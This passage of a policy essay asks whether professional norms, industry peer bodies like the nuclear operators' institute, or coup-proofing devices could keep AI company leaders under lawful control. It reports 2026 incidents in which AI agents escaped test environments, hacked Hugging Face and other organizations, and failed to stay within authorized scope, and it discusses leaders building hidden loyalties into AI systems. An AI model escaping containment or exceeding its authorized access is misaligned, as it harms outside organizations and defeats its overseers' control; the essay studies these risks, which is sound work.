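The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, which may have narrowed the difference. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 28 percent of students who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 44 percent of the control group, and the professionals differed in the same direction. Participants reported only what they would do, with no job at stake and no board to punish them, so the experiment provides little evidence about a code with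 real sanctions.

Other research on whether codes of ethics affect decisions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues modeled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, who also found no significant effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. In their own experiment, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would build the cheating software. Those students may already have cared more about ethics. But if knowing about the scandal did influence them, teaching developers about past disasters may do more than giving them a list of principles.

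### "Pacing the Frontier" and other beginnings

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

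A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy from the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

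Competitors publicly agreed about a danger in their own work, which is some evidence of a shared identity but still far from corporateness in Huntington's sense. Those who signed did so as employees of AI companies, and they included a recruiter and a public-sector account executive as well as researchers. Almost a quarter of those on the first list withheld their names. The signatories asked a government to create the restraint that a strong profession would partly supply itself, and none promised to refuse any work or to shun colleagues who broke a rule.

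The statement also fits awkwardly with the political silence that Huntington required of officers. Some signatories still came close to his idea of deference. Zvi quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to decide the pace of progress. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees had organized against the government. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused officials of pressuring companies to abandon ethical limits on military AI, and of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. Such solidarity could make it harder for a government to misuse developers, but also for a lawful government to direct them.

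Rival companies have also worked together on safety research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. This was peer inspection on a small scale, though neither company gained the power to make the other change anything. According to Lawfare, all the major frontier developers except xAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

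Governments have supplied many of the common standards. OpenAI lists voluntary White House commitments, pre-release testing with a federal center, the European Union's code of practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies that follow the same outside rules may behave alike without developing a professional conscience of their own.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year as a system of peer discipline, because they believed that one company's accident could damage them all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can help make frontier AI safer.

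INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the inspections worked.

1. INPO and the utilities jointly wrote performance objectives, which often went beyond what the law required.
2. Teams regularly inspected every plant and the corporate offices that supported it. They included working staff from other utilities, who supplied more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.
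3. INPO gave each utility a written report and a numerical score, which both sides kept confidential.
4. INPO checked that the utility had fixed the problems.
5. If a utility did not respond, INPO's chief executive approached the utility's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. INPO could finally suspend its membership.

By 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Pressure on leaders was often enough, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes compulsory meetings at which chief executives discussed their plants' evaluations. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered two reactors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of operator misconduct. The utility's president resigned the next February after a scathing INPO report, according to TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on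 nuclear safety. The NRC had already closed the reactors by then, so peer criticism and legal force worked together in this case.

In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant ran at 63 percent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median capacity use was above 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. These figures are INPO's own, and they do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC was also tightening its supervision after Three Mile Island.

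INPO could press its members this hard partly because other institutions stood behind it. AI companies have only parts of this support.

Suspension from INPO would have limited a utility's ability to buy insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer could read INPO's evaluations. The market for AI insurance is much less developed. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can give private standards force, as they do when they grade how strictly towns enforce building codes. But they can do this only for risks they are willing to cover.

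The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, licenses reactors and can close them. INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of any defects that utilities are legally required to report. The U.S. government has also intervened against AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. She describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, which makes it hard for peers to prepare one another to meet a known standard.

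Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires every nuclear operator to contribute retrospective premiums if any operator has a major accident. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies have no such shared liability, and could even gain customers if a competitor had an accident.

AI companies share a common reputation to some extent. The Hugging Face breach alarmed people across the industry, and "Pacing the Frontier" followed within days. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor win their customers. Frontier AI companies compete directly, and RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation of AI security is adequate. An OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi says a coordinated slowdown would also raise antitrust problems.

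INPO is now having trouble recruiting companies that resemble AI start-ups. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and that the NRC's chair considers INPO's inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Many of the nine have roots in Silicon Valley. Newcomers have not seen the benefits of membership and tend to regard it as red tape. A voluntary AI body would face the same problem with any new developer that catches up with the leaders.

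Voluntary standards can also displace legal ones. Lochbaum (2011), a former NRC instructor, testified that the agency's inspectors had no authority to judge whether plants' guidelines for severe accidents would work, because the guidelines were voluntary. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. When a presidential commission considered an INPO-like body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chair told Claims Journal that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

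Even a successful AI version of INPO would cover only part of what objective control requires. INPO's inspectors check whether a plant is run safely. They do not ask whether its owner is loyal to the constitution, and an AI company could run its systems very safely while planning to use them unlawfully.

### Professions as interest groups

A state might decide to build the missing institutions by licensing developers and creating a board that could expel them. Sociologists' work on professions gives it reason for caution, because self-regulation can keep competitors out without removing bad members. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that professions organize to control a market, limiting who may offer a service so that they can turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Eliot Freidson found that American doctors were reluctant to discipline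 colleagues even when they knew the work was poor.

AI companies have obvious opportunities to use safety rules this way. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. Willison reports that Anthropic called in July 2026 for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company gave security reasons, including the danger that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States. Such a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations. That commercial interest does not make the security argument wrong, but it is a reason not to let the leading companies write the rules alone.

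Lawfare proposes a compromise modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes binding rules for American brokers under federal supervision. A similar body for AI would have the power to discipline, which today's associations lack, and the government could reject or modify rules that served only the largest companies. But the power to modify rules would also let a president's appointees rewrite them to punish companies that had refused to help him.

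## Whether professional norms would restrain a company's leaders

Even if AI developers became a full profession, with schools, a code and a board that could expel members, its norms might not restrain a leader who wanted power. The best evidence comes from armies. Several officer corps met nearly all of Huntington's criteria for a profession, and some of them still overthrew their governments.

### Professionals who turned on their governments

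Samuel Finer warned that professionals may serve the state against its government, and *The Man on Horseback* (1962) explains how. Officers who see themselves as the nation's guardians against foreign enemies tend to feel used, and to blame the politicians, if a government orders them to use force on their own citizens. Finer wrote that the strain on their loyalty "is often too great" and leads them to disobey or even act against the government (quoted in Maurer 2025).

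Professional armies have brought down governments in both France and Brazil. *Counterinsurgency, Military Education, and the Erosion of Apolitical Professionalism* (Chisholm, 2018) ranks the French army of the 1950s among the world's most professional, based on how extensively it educated its officers. That army brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958 and later plotted against the regime that followed. Brazil's army, the most professional in Latin America, overthrew the country's elected government in 1964.

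Poverty does not explain both coups, because France was richer per head than the Western European average. Weak government alone does not explain them either, because France's Third Republic was also weak, but its army never seriously threatened it, even during the Dreyfus Affair.

Chisholm traces both coups to what officers learned in their own schools. While fighting in Indochina and Algeria, French officers developed a doctrine of "revolutionary war", which treated the enemy's struggle as ideological and all-embracing and called for a response of the same kind. Brazilian officers adapted it into a Doctrine of National Security, which their senior military schools taught. Huntington relied on such schools to keep officers out of politics, but these taught officers that politics was part of their job.

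In a 1973 article on Brazil and Peru, the political scientist Alfred Stepan distinguished a "new professionalism," which dealt with internal security and national development, from the old kind, which dealt with defense against foreign enemies. As *Origins of the "New Professionalism" of the Brazilian Military* (1979) summarizes his argument, Brazilian officers had a different idea of the profession from Huntington's, rather than having lapsed from his. In Peru, the same outlook made it easier for the army to enter government and then harder for it to leave.

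Armies with a wide role do not always stage coups. Pion-Berlin describes Latin American armies that have more recently taken on internal missions at the request of elected governments, without exploiting those missions for political gain. These armies obey partly out of duty and partly because they hope for bigger budgets, better pay and new equipment.

It is circular to defend Huntington's theory by saying that officers who seize power were never truly professional. Risa Brooks points out that Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of political behavior, which professionalism was also meant to explain. A government that relied on this definition would learn that its officers were unprofessional only when they attempted a coup. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of professionalism, such as schooling or promotion on merit, and by that measure France and Brazil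 count against the theory. The two cases suggest that what members of a profession believe matters more than how professional they are, though they do not show that professionalism causes coups, since many well-schooled armies have never attempted one.

AI companies have unusually ambitious missions. OpenAI's, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A leader who takes such a mission seriously has a client, humanity, that ranks above any government, much as French officers put the nation above the Fourth Republic. There is no public evidence that any company leader has concluded from this that they should seize power. But a code of conduct that required AI developers to serve humanity, without also requiring them to obey lawful government, would not rule out that argument.

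### Three paradoxes in the American norms

The American military has never overthrown a government, but Brooks finds three paradoxes in the norms it took from Huntington.

First, these norms make political activity easier even though they forbid it, because an officer who believes that professionals are apolitical by definition has little reason to examine his own conduct. Two surveys asked people who had served at high levels in the military what an officer should do if a senior civilian in the Defense Department asked for something "unwise". In the late 1990s, 28 percent thought it appropriate to leave the service in protest. By 2013 this had risen to 63 percent, and 23 percent thought the officer should resist the order even at the risk of a court-martial. Gregory Foster, who taught at the National Defense University, found that more than a third of the officers he surveyed did not think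 mass resignations over government policy would be a crisis in civil-military relations.

The surveys asked about unwise orders, not unlawful ones. An officer who resigns in public protest over an unwise order makes it harder for elected leaders to take a decision that is rightly theirs. The figures have limits because the respondents in the two main surveys were veterans, who no longer risked their careers by answering, and because people often say they would resist and then don't.

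The second paradox is that Huntington's norms support civilians' formal authority but weaken their actual control. Officers who regard autonomy as their right come to see supervision as interference, and civilians who agree stop supervising. President Trump left many more decisions to commanders during his first term. In those years, the American command in Afghanistan began to keep its figures on Afghan forces' performance secret, and in 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. Nobody disobeyed the president, but the public could no longer see much of what the military was doing.

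The third is that the norms make officers better at fighting and worse at strategy, because officers who follow them treat a war's purpose as somebody else's responsibility. Her main example is General McChrystal's description of himself as a technician.

All three paradoxes could arise in an AI company. A chief executive who believes he works for humanity may not notice when he is exercising political power. A company that thinks only its own experts can judge its systems will resent inspectors. The third paradox would be the most useful to a leader who wanted power. Building a hidden loyalty into an AI system takes many small technical jobs, and engineers who see themselves as technicians might do each one well without asking what it was for.

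### Two tests of obedience

Kori Schake offers a more practical way to judge whether norms are working. According to Rodman's (2025) review of her book *The State and the Soldier*, she asks whether the president can dismiss military leaders with impunity and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. The American military has consistently passed both tests. Schake wrote about armies, so her tests need some adjustment to fit a company.

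An American president has no general power to dismiss a private company's chief executive, and a law that created one would invite subjective control. A comparable check within a company depends on whether the people entitled to remove its leader could do so in practice. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At Meta, nobody has even the formal power to remove Mark Zuckerberg against his will, because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

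The second test has to distinguish laws from contracts. Finer counted an army's refusal to act at its government's request as intervention, which is right for an army. But a company may turn down a contract, so it fails the test only if it defies a binding law or order. Anthropic passed when it suspended two models to comply with export controls. Modern American officers rarely defy the government openly. Rodman says they more often shirk by putting bureaucratic obstacles in the way of policies they dislike. An AI company can shirk more easily than an army, because a regulator may not know enough to tell whether a technical delay is genuine.

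Both tests measure obedience, so they cover only one of the two dangers. An army that helped a defeated president stay in office would pass both. Schake's history suggests a test for the other danger. In December 1867, while the House of Representatives was considering impeaching President Andrew Johnson, Congress compelled General Ulysses Grant to testify about the president's policies. Schake considers this the most trying moment in the history of American civil-military relations, and Grant sided with Congress in its constitutional role. A company should similarly be tested on whether its leaders would tell legislators the truth about work for a president who wanted it kept secret.

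### OpenAI in November 2023

The clearest trial of the first test came on November 17, 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors, and neither the staff nor Microsoft, the largest investor, had a vote. Five days later OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

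The staff did much to decide the outcome. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

Employees had a financial reason to sign. They had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed with the company. They may also have signed out of fear. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that people were scared to go against Altman. But the staff had a reasonable complaint about how the board had acted. It had given them no specific grounds for a decision that endangered the company, and according to their letter it had told executives that the company's destruction could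 be consistent with the mission. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Regulation played no visible part. The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, and they were enforcing the norm that a chief executive must be honest with his board. Altman won without having to break any rule, because the employees could take the company's value elsewhere. It was as if an army's officers had threatened to join another army unless the government reinstated their general.

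The dispute shows that staff who are able to refuse their leader will not necessarily do so. They may instead use their leverage against the people whose job is to restrain him. The dispute was not about political power, and none of this shows that Altman wanted it.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

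Commercial interest explains this well, since a company that stops alone loses customers to those that continue. Concern for the public could also explain it, because if the most careful developer stops, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. Both motives lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from it which one moved Anthropic's leaders.

It may not matter for control which it was, because Anthropic wrote the pledge, judged its own compliance and, unlike an army officer, who cannot amend his oath, could change the terms once they became expensive. Google also changed its published principles in February 2025, removing a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

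Anthropic was firmer in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to drop its limits on military use at the risk of losing government business. Leaders may keep to a norm when a customer pressures them but not when a rival might overtake them. Two decisions by one company are weak evidence for this, but it would explain why Anthropic's new policy makes pausing depend on what competitors do.

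### The pauses of 2026

Companies did pause some training a few months later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organizations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

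In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press linked to incidents over the summer in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

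Staff pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. More than 300 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" three weeks before the company announced the pause. But the break-in alone gave its leaders sufficient reason to stop.

Fear of regulation is harder to assess. In September a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. But by the middle of that month, President Trump had publicly rejected new guardrails for AI. The companies had some reason to worry about Congress and the agencies, but much less about the White House.

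OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release the model and to hold it back. Delaying a product costs money, and competitors were releasing models that month. But a developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits, and businesses have little use for an agent that ignores its limits. OpenAI had also begun to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so the model it was holding back, a successor, was not its only new product.

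A safety norm probably had some influence too. No regulator had publicly ordered the pauses, and a company that cared only about sales might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning. These pauses are the best recent evidence that norms can change what AI companies do.

The companies' pauses are poor evidence of whether professional norms would restrain a leader who wants power. The pauses delayed the companies, but nobody had to give up control of anything. A leader planning a coup would also have paused, because an AI system that exceeds its authorized scope endangers anyone plotting with it.

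### The case for norms

The best case for norms starts with George Washington, who commanded a victorious army and gave up his command. Schake traces the principles of American military professionalism more to Washington than to Huntington. Washington deferred to Congress on strategy and money even when he thought it wrong or slow. Rodman stresses that Schake admires Washington's political judgment rather than any indifference to politics, since he knew his restraint would strengthen some institutions over others.

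His example took a long time to spread. In the republic's first hundred years, several generals challenged elected leaders, including the future presidents Zachary Taylor and Ulysses Grant. James Wilkinson, the army's commanding general, conspired with the former vice president Aaron Burr. Given this history, AI companies' weak norms are not surprising and may still develop.

Norms also cover cases that rules miss. Civilian officials could never have physically stopped the American army from taking power. The army's restraint depended on officers who thought a coup was wrong and expected their colleagues to agree. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) revisits his criticism of Huntington and Janowitz from thirty years earlier. He now thinks he was right in theory but perhaps not in practice, because the years since have shown how much American civil-military relations depend on norms. The most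 demanding norm is that civilians have "the right to be wrong". He wants scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build trust.

The argument against relying on professional norms at AI companies is partly that norms take time to develop. The American army had about a century to absorb Washington's example, and its muskets limited the harm its mistakes could do. Forethought's scenarios leave years at most. Norms also depend on luck. *The American Civil-Military Relationship*, a 2025 post in the history series *Collections*, stresses how much the country's founding depended on particular personalities and choices. A state that relies on norms before they are established is relying on the character of whoever is in charge, which at frontier AI companies is very few people.

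American officers also had external reasons to follow their norms. Congress paid them, presidents could dismiss them, and courts-martial could punish them. The norms may have worked so well partly because officers risked dismissal or punishment for breaking them. If so, professional norms at AI companies would be useful alongside enforceable rules but a poor replacement for them.

### When staff can no longer refuse

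Norms can restrain a leader in two ways. The leader may accept limits, for example by leaving office when the board says so or by never asking for a system that is secretly loyal to him. The staff may also refuse to help him. A leader with no conscience, the kind a state most needs to restrain, won't accept limits himself, but his staff can still restrain him if he needs their help and enough of them refuse.

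Refusing orders is hard even for soldiers, who must obey lawful orders and reject unlawful ones. Maurer argues that American law has no proper framework for deciding when generals may resist a president who uses the army against protesters, and proposes that Congress enact a "safe harbor". AI developers have even less guidance, and they may have little idea from their work how someone will use it.

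Researchers nevertheless have considerable leverage for as long as the company needs them, as OpenAI's board discovered, and in 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could run without them. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

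If this trend continued, staff norms would weaken well before the last employee left, because the leader could give a refused task to an AI system. A letter signed by 90 percent of employees would not be much of a threat if the company could do without them. Fewer people would see the whole of a project, so fewer could report it. The leader could also choose the small remaining staff for loyalty.

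A company could give its AI systems the norm of refusal, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude attempts to do. This would restore some resistance to a leader's orders, and the systems would have no financial stake in share sales. But a company can train a new version of a model without the instruction to refuse more quickly and easily than an army can retrain its officers to accept a coup. The norm would bind the leader only if someone outside his control could check what the company had trained its models to do.

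Automation could also remove an obstacle that has hampered military rulers. Finer thought armies had two political weaknesses. The first was that they lacked the skills to run an advanced society, so even military dictators needed civilians. In March 1961 soldiers held only 7 of 16 cabinet posts in Iraq and 3 of 14 in Pakistan. The second was that armies lacked a recognized right to govern, and ruling by force alone invited further challenges, as in Iraq's six coups between 1936 and 1941. A company whose systems could do the work of officials might escape the first weakness, but it would still lack a recognized right to govern. Finer expected intervention to be weakest where people were strongly attached to their civilian institutions. Judges, soldiers, officials and voters hold that attachment, and a company's leader does not employ them.

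## Control through loyalty, political appointments and penetration

A government that doubts a company's professional norms can try to choose the company's leaders itself or place its own people beside them. This is subjective control, and rulers who feared their own armies have the most experience of it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups by 1970, on Quinlivan's count. Hafez al-Asad then seized power there and was still president when Quinlivan wrote, as was Saddam Hussein in Iraq.

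### Quinlivan's devices

All three regimes appointed people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or sect to the posts that plotters would need. Saddam used Baath Party files, which recorded each member's tribe, to put trusted men in key positions, and he married two of his daughters to important officials. In Syria, Asad and other members of the Alawite sect held nearly all the main positions of power by 1970.

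These groups were small. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis, and Alawites about 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force can take as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. A minority this small can therefore police a country only if nearly all its men take part, and it cannot fill a large army as well. Rulers also have to arm people they don't fully trust, so they need other protections against them.

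One method of control is a parallel armed force, which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all created. The force has to be near the capital, carry the same heavy weapons as the army and report to the ruler through a separate chain of command, so that coup plotters must expect a fight. It does not need to be able to win a civil war. The Saudi National Guard recruited from tribes that had stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, and its main garrisons were between the capital and the regular army.

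The commander of a parallel force may become a threat himself. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, wanted to succeed him. Asad brought other loyal units into the city, and the two sides faced each other for about a month before Rifaat backed down.

Overlapping security agencies reduce the danger from any one loyalist. In June 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. The regime then created more agencies and had them watch the army and one another. One of them, with 5,000 members, could place agents at every level of the armed forces. Rivalry gave each agency a reason to be active. The agencies were also tied to the regime because they had taken part in its crimes and could not expect a new government to spare them.

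These methods of control are expensive. Saudi Arabia and Iraq paid for them with oil revenue, while Syria, which had less of it, let officials profit from import licenses and smuggling.

Quinlivan also counts technical training as a way to prevent coups. A skilled officer understands how strong the parallel force is, so he wants more units on his side before he moves, and every additional conspirator makes discovery more likely. The three regimes therefore encouraged what Huntington calls expertise while suppressing corporateness, the officer corps' common identity.

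### Whether rulers are safer

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often the same devices fail. De Bruin tested counterbalancing on a wider sample in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), combining statistics from many countries with sixteen case studies. For a later book, she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, including rulers who fell as well as those who survived (*6+1 Questions*, 2021).

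She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. This is a real benefit to a ruler, since nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The case studies of twelve failed attempts and four successful ones suggest that members of a presidential guard or militia have a reason to resist a coup because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. This incentive mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces.

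However, counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, particularly a popular militia or an intelligence service. De Bruin found no statistically significant change for presidential guards or militarized police. She thinks new rivals provoke the army, but concedes that her data cannot rule out that rulers create these forces because they already expect a coup. An armed counterweight also made an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

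Other researchers disagree about how much these measures deter coups. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses a global sample from 1961 to 2000, finds that both counterbalancing and generous military funding discourage coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated measures give rulers time but leave the underlying risk high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) suggest that such findings may differ because measures that work against elite officers may not work against lower-ranking ones. On balance, there is better evidence that counterbalancing defeats coups than that it deters them.

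### What armies lose

Many of the skills that help an army win a war would also help it carry out a coup. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) therefore argues that rulers at serious risk of a coup are unlikely to organize their armies for maximum effectiveness, even when they face a dangerous foreign enemy.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used data on battlefield outcomes to study how coup-proofing affects military performance. They argue that it damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes different units harder to coordinate, so a country fights worse the more it coup-proofs relative to its opponent. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used a new data set and found that states that coup-proofed were also substantially less likely to win whole wars, even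 after accounting for regime type and material strength. These statistics can't fully separate the effects of coup-proofing from those of the political weakness that leads rulers to adopt it.

The 1973 war against Israel offers a closer comparison, because Egypt and Syria had both just received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the units that protected the regime and held those units back, so its surprise first assault went ahead without its best tanks. Quinlivan points out that parallel units are often good individually, with better weapons and longer training, but performance suffers when they have to fight alongside the regular army. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

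Rulers trade safety from their armies against the ability to use them, and they adjust the balance as their fears change. During the war with Iran, Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade to seven by 1986. When Saddam and his commanders began to fear defeat in 1987, they expanded it to twenty-eight brigades. Saddam could not find that many reliable men in his hometown, so the Guard began to recruit from many communities and to select for competence.

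Some rulers look for power that does not depend on the army. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their forces to prevent coups try to compensate with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Military AI could appeal to them for the same reason, especially if it needed few officers to operate it.

### The same devices at an AI company

None of these writers discusses AI companies, so the parallels in the table are an extrapolation.

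| Device | In an army | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | Relatives and fellow tribesmen in key commands | The ruler's allies as chief executive or directors |
| Parallel force | Guard units outside the normal chain of command | A favored developer or state laboratory that could replace the others |
| Overlapping agencies | Secret services that watch the army and one another | Officials or party members in the company who report separately |
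| Skill without common identity | Trained officers in a divided corps | Skilled researchers who cannot organize or leave |
| Money | Higher pay, subsidies and import licenses | Contracts, investment and export licenses |

Quinlivan's arithmetic would restrict a ruler much less if AI systems did most of the policing, because the ruler might need only a few loyalists at the company that trained those systems.

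Appointing leaders for loyalty would probably make an AI company less competent, as it does an army. Joseph Fan, T. J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang (2007) studied 790 Chinese state companies that had recently sold shares to the public. About 27 percent had a chief executive who was a current or former government official, and their shares performed almost 18 percent worse over three years than those of the other companies. The government may have sent officials to companies that were already weaker, so the appointments may not explain the whole gap. But an AI company depends more than most on people rivals want to hire, and the best researchers are unlikely to stay long under a chief executive chosen mainly for loyalty.

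### China: the party inside the company

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and China's company law requires companies to provide the necessary conditions for it. According to official figures, 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. The organization takes part in major decisions in state-owned companies, while its stated role in private companies is to carry out party policy, see that the company obeys the law and help the business develop.

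Many of these organizations do little more than hold study sessions and social events, so a company that has one is not necessarily run by the party. But allegiance to the party is part of their purpose. In September 2020 the party's leadership issued guidelines on its work with private business, in which it called for a core of business people the party could rely on at crucial moments.

In April 2018, Chinese regulators ordered ByteDance, now one of the country's leading AI developers, to close a popular app for jokes and videos because of vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for letting the company stray from "socialist core values". He promised to strengthen Communist Party work in the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A general rule against vulgarity would be legal oversight, but the promise of more party work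 is subjective control because it could only have been made to the Communist Party.

Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state a say in a company out of proportion to its investment. In April 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. It appointed Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. The government says such shares are for supervising news and other online content, and ByteDance said its subsidiary needed the arrangement for its licenses.

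This is penetration. The director answers to a state controlled by a party, so the share also ties the company to that party. But both stakes are in businesses that distribute content, so they are poor evidence about who controls the training of AI models.

Travel limits apply to people rather than companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. The following month, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just made it famous, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. The reported reason was to protect secrets.

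On that account, the travel limits depend on what a person knows, so they are not strictly a condition of allegiance. Many governments restrict travel by people who hold secrets. But the limits also weaken researchers' independence by making it harder to leave. OpenAI's employees could overrule their board in 2023 because they could leave for Microsoft. A researcher without a passport has much less leverage over his chief executive or his government.

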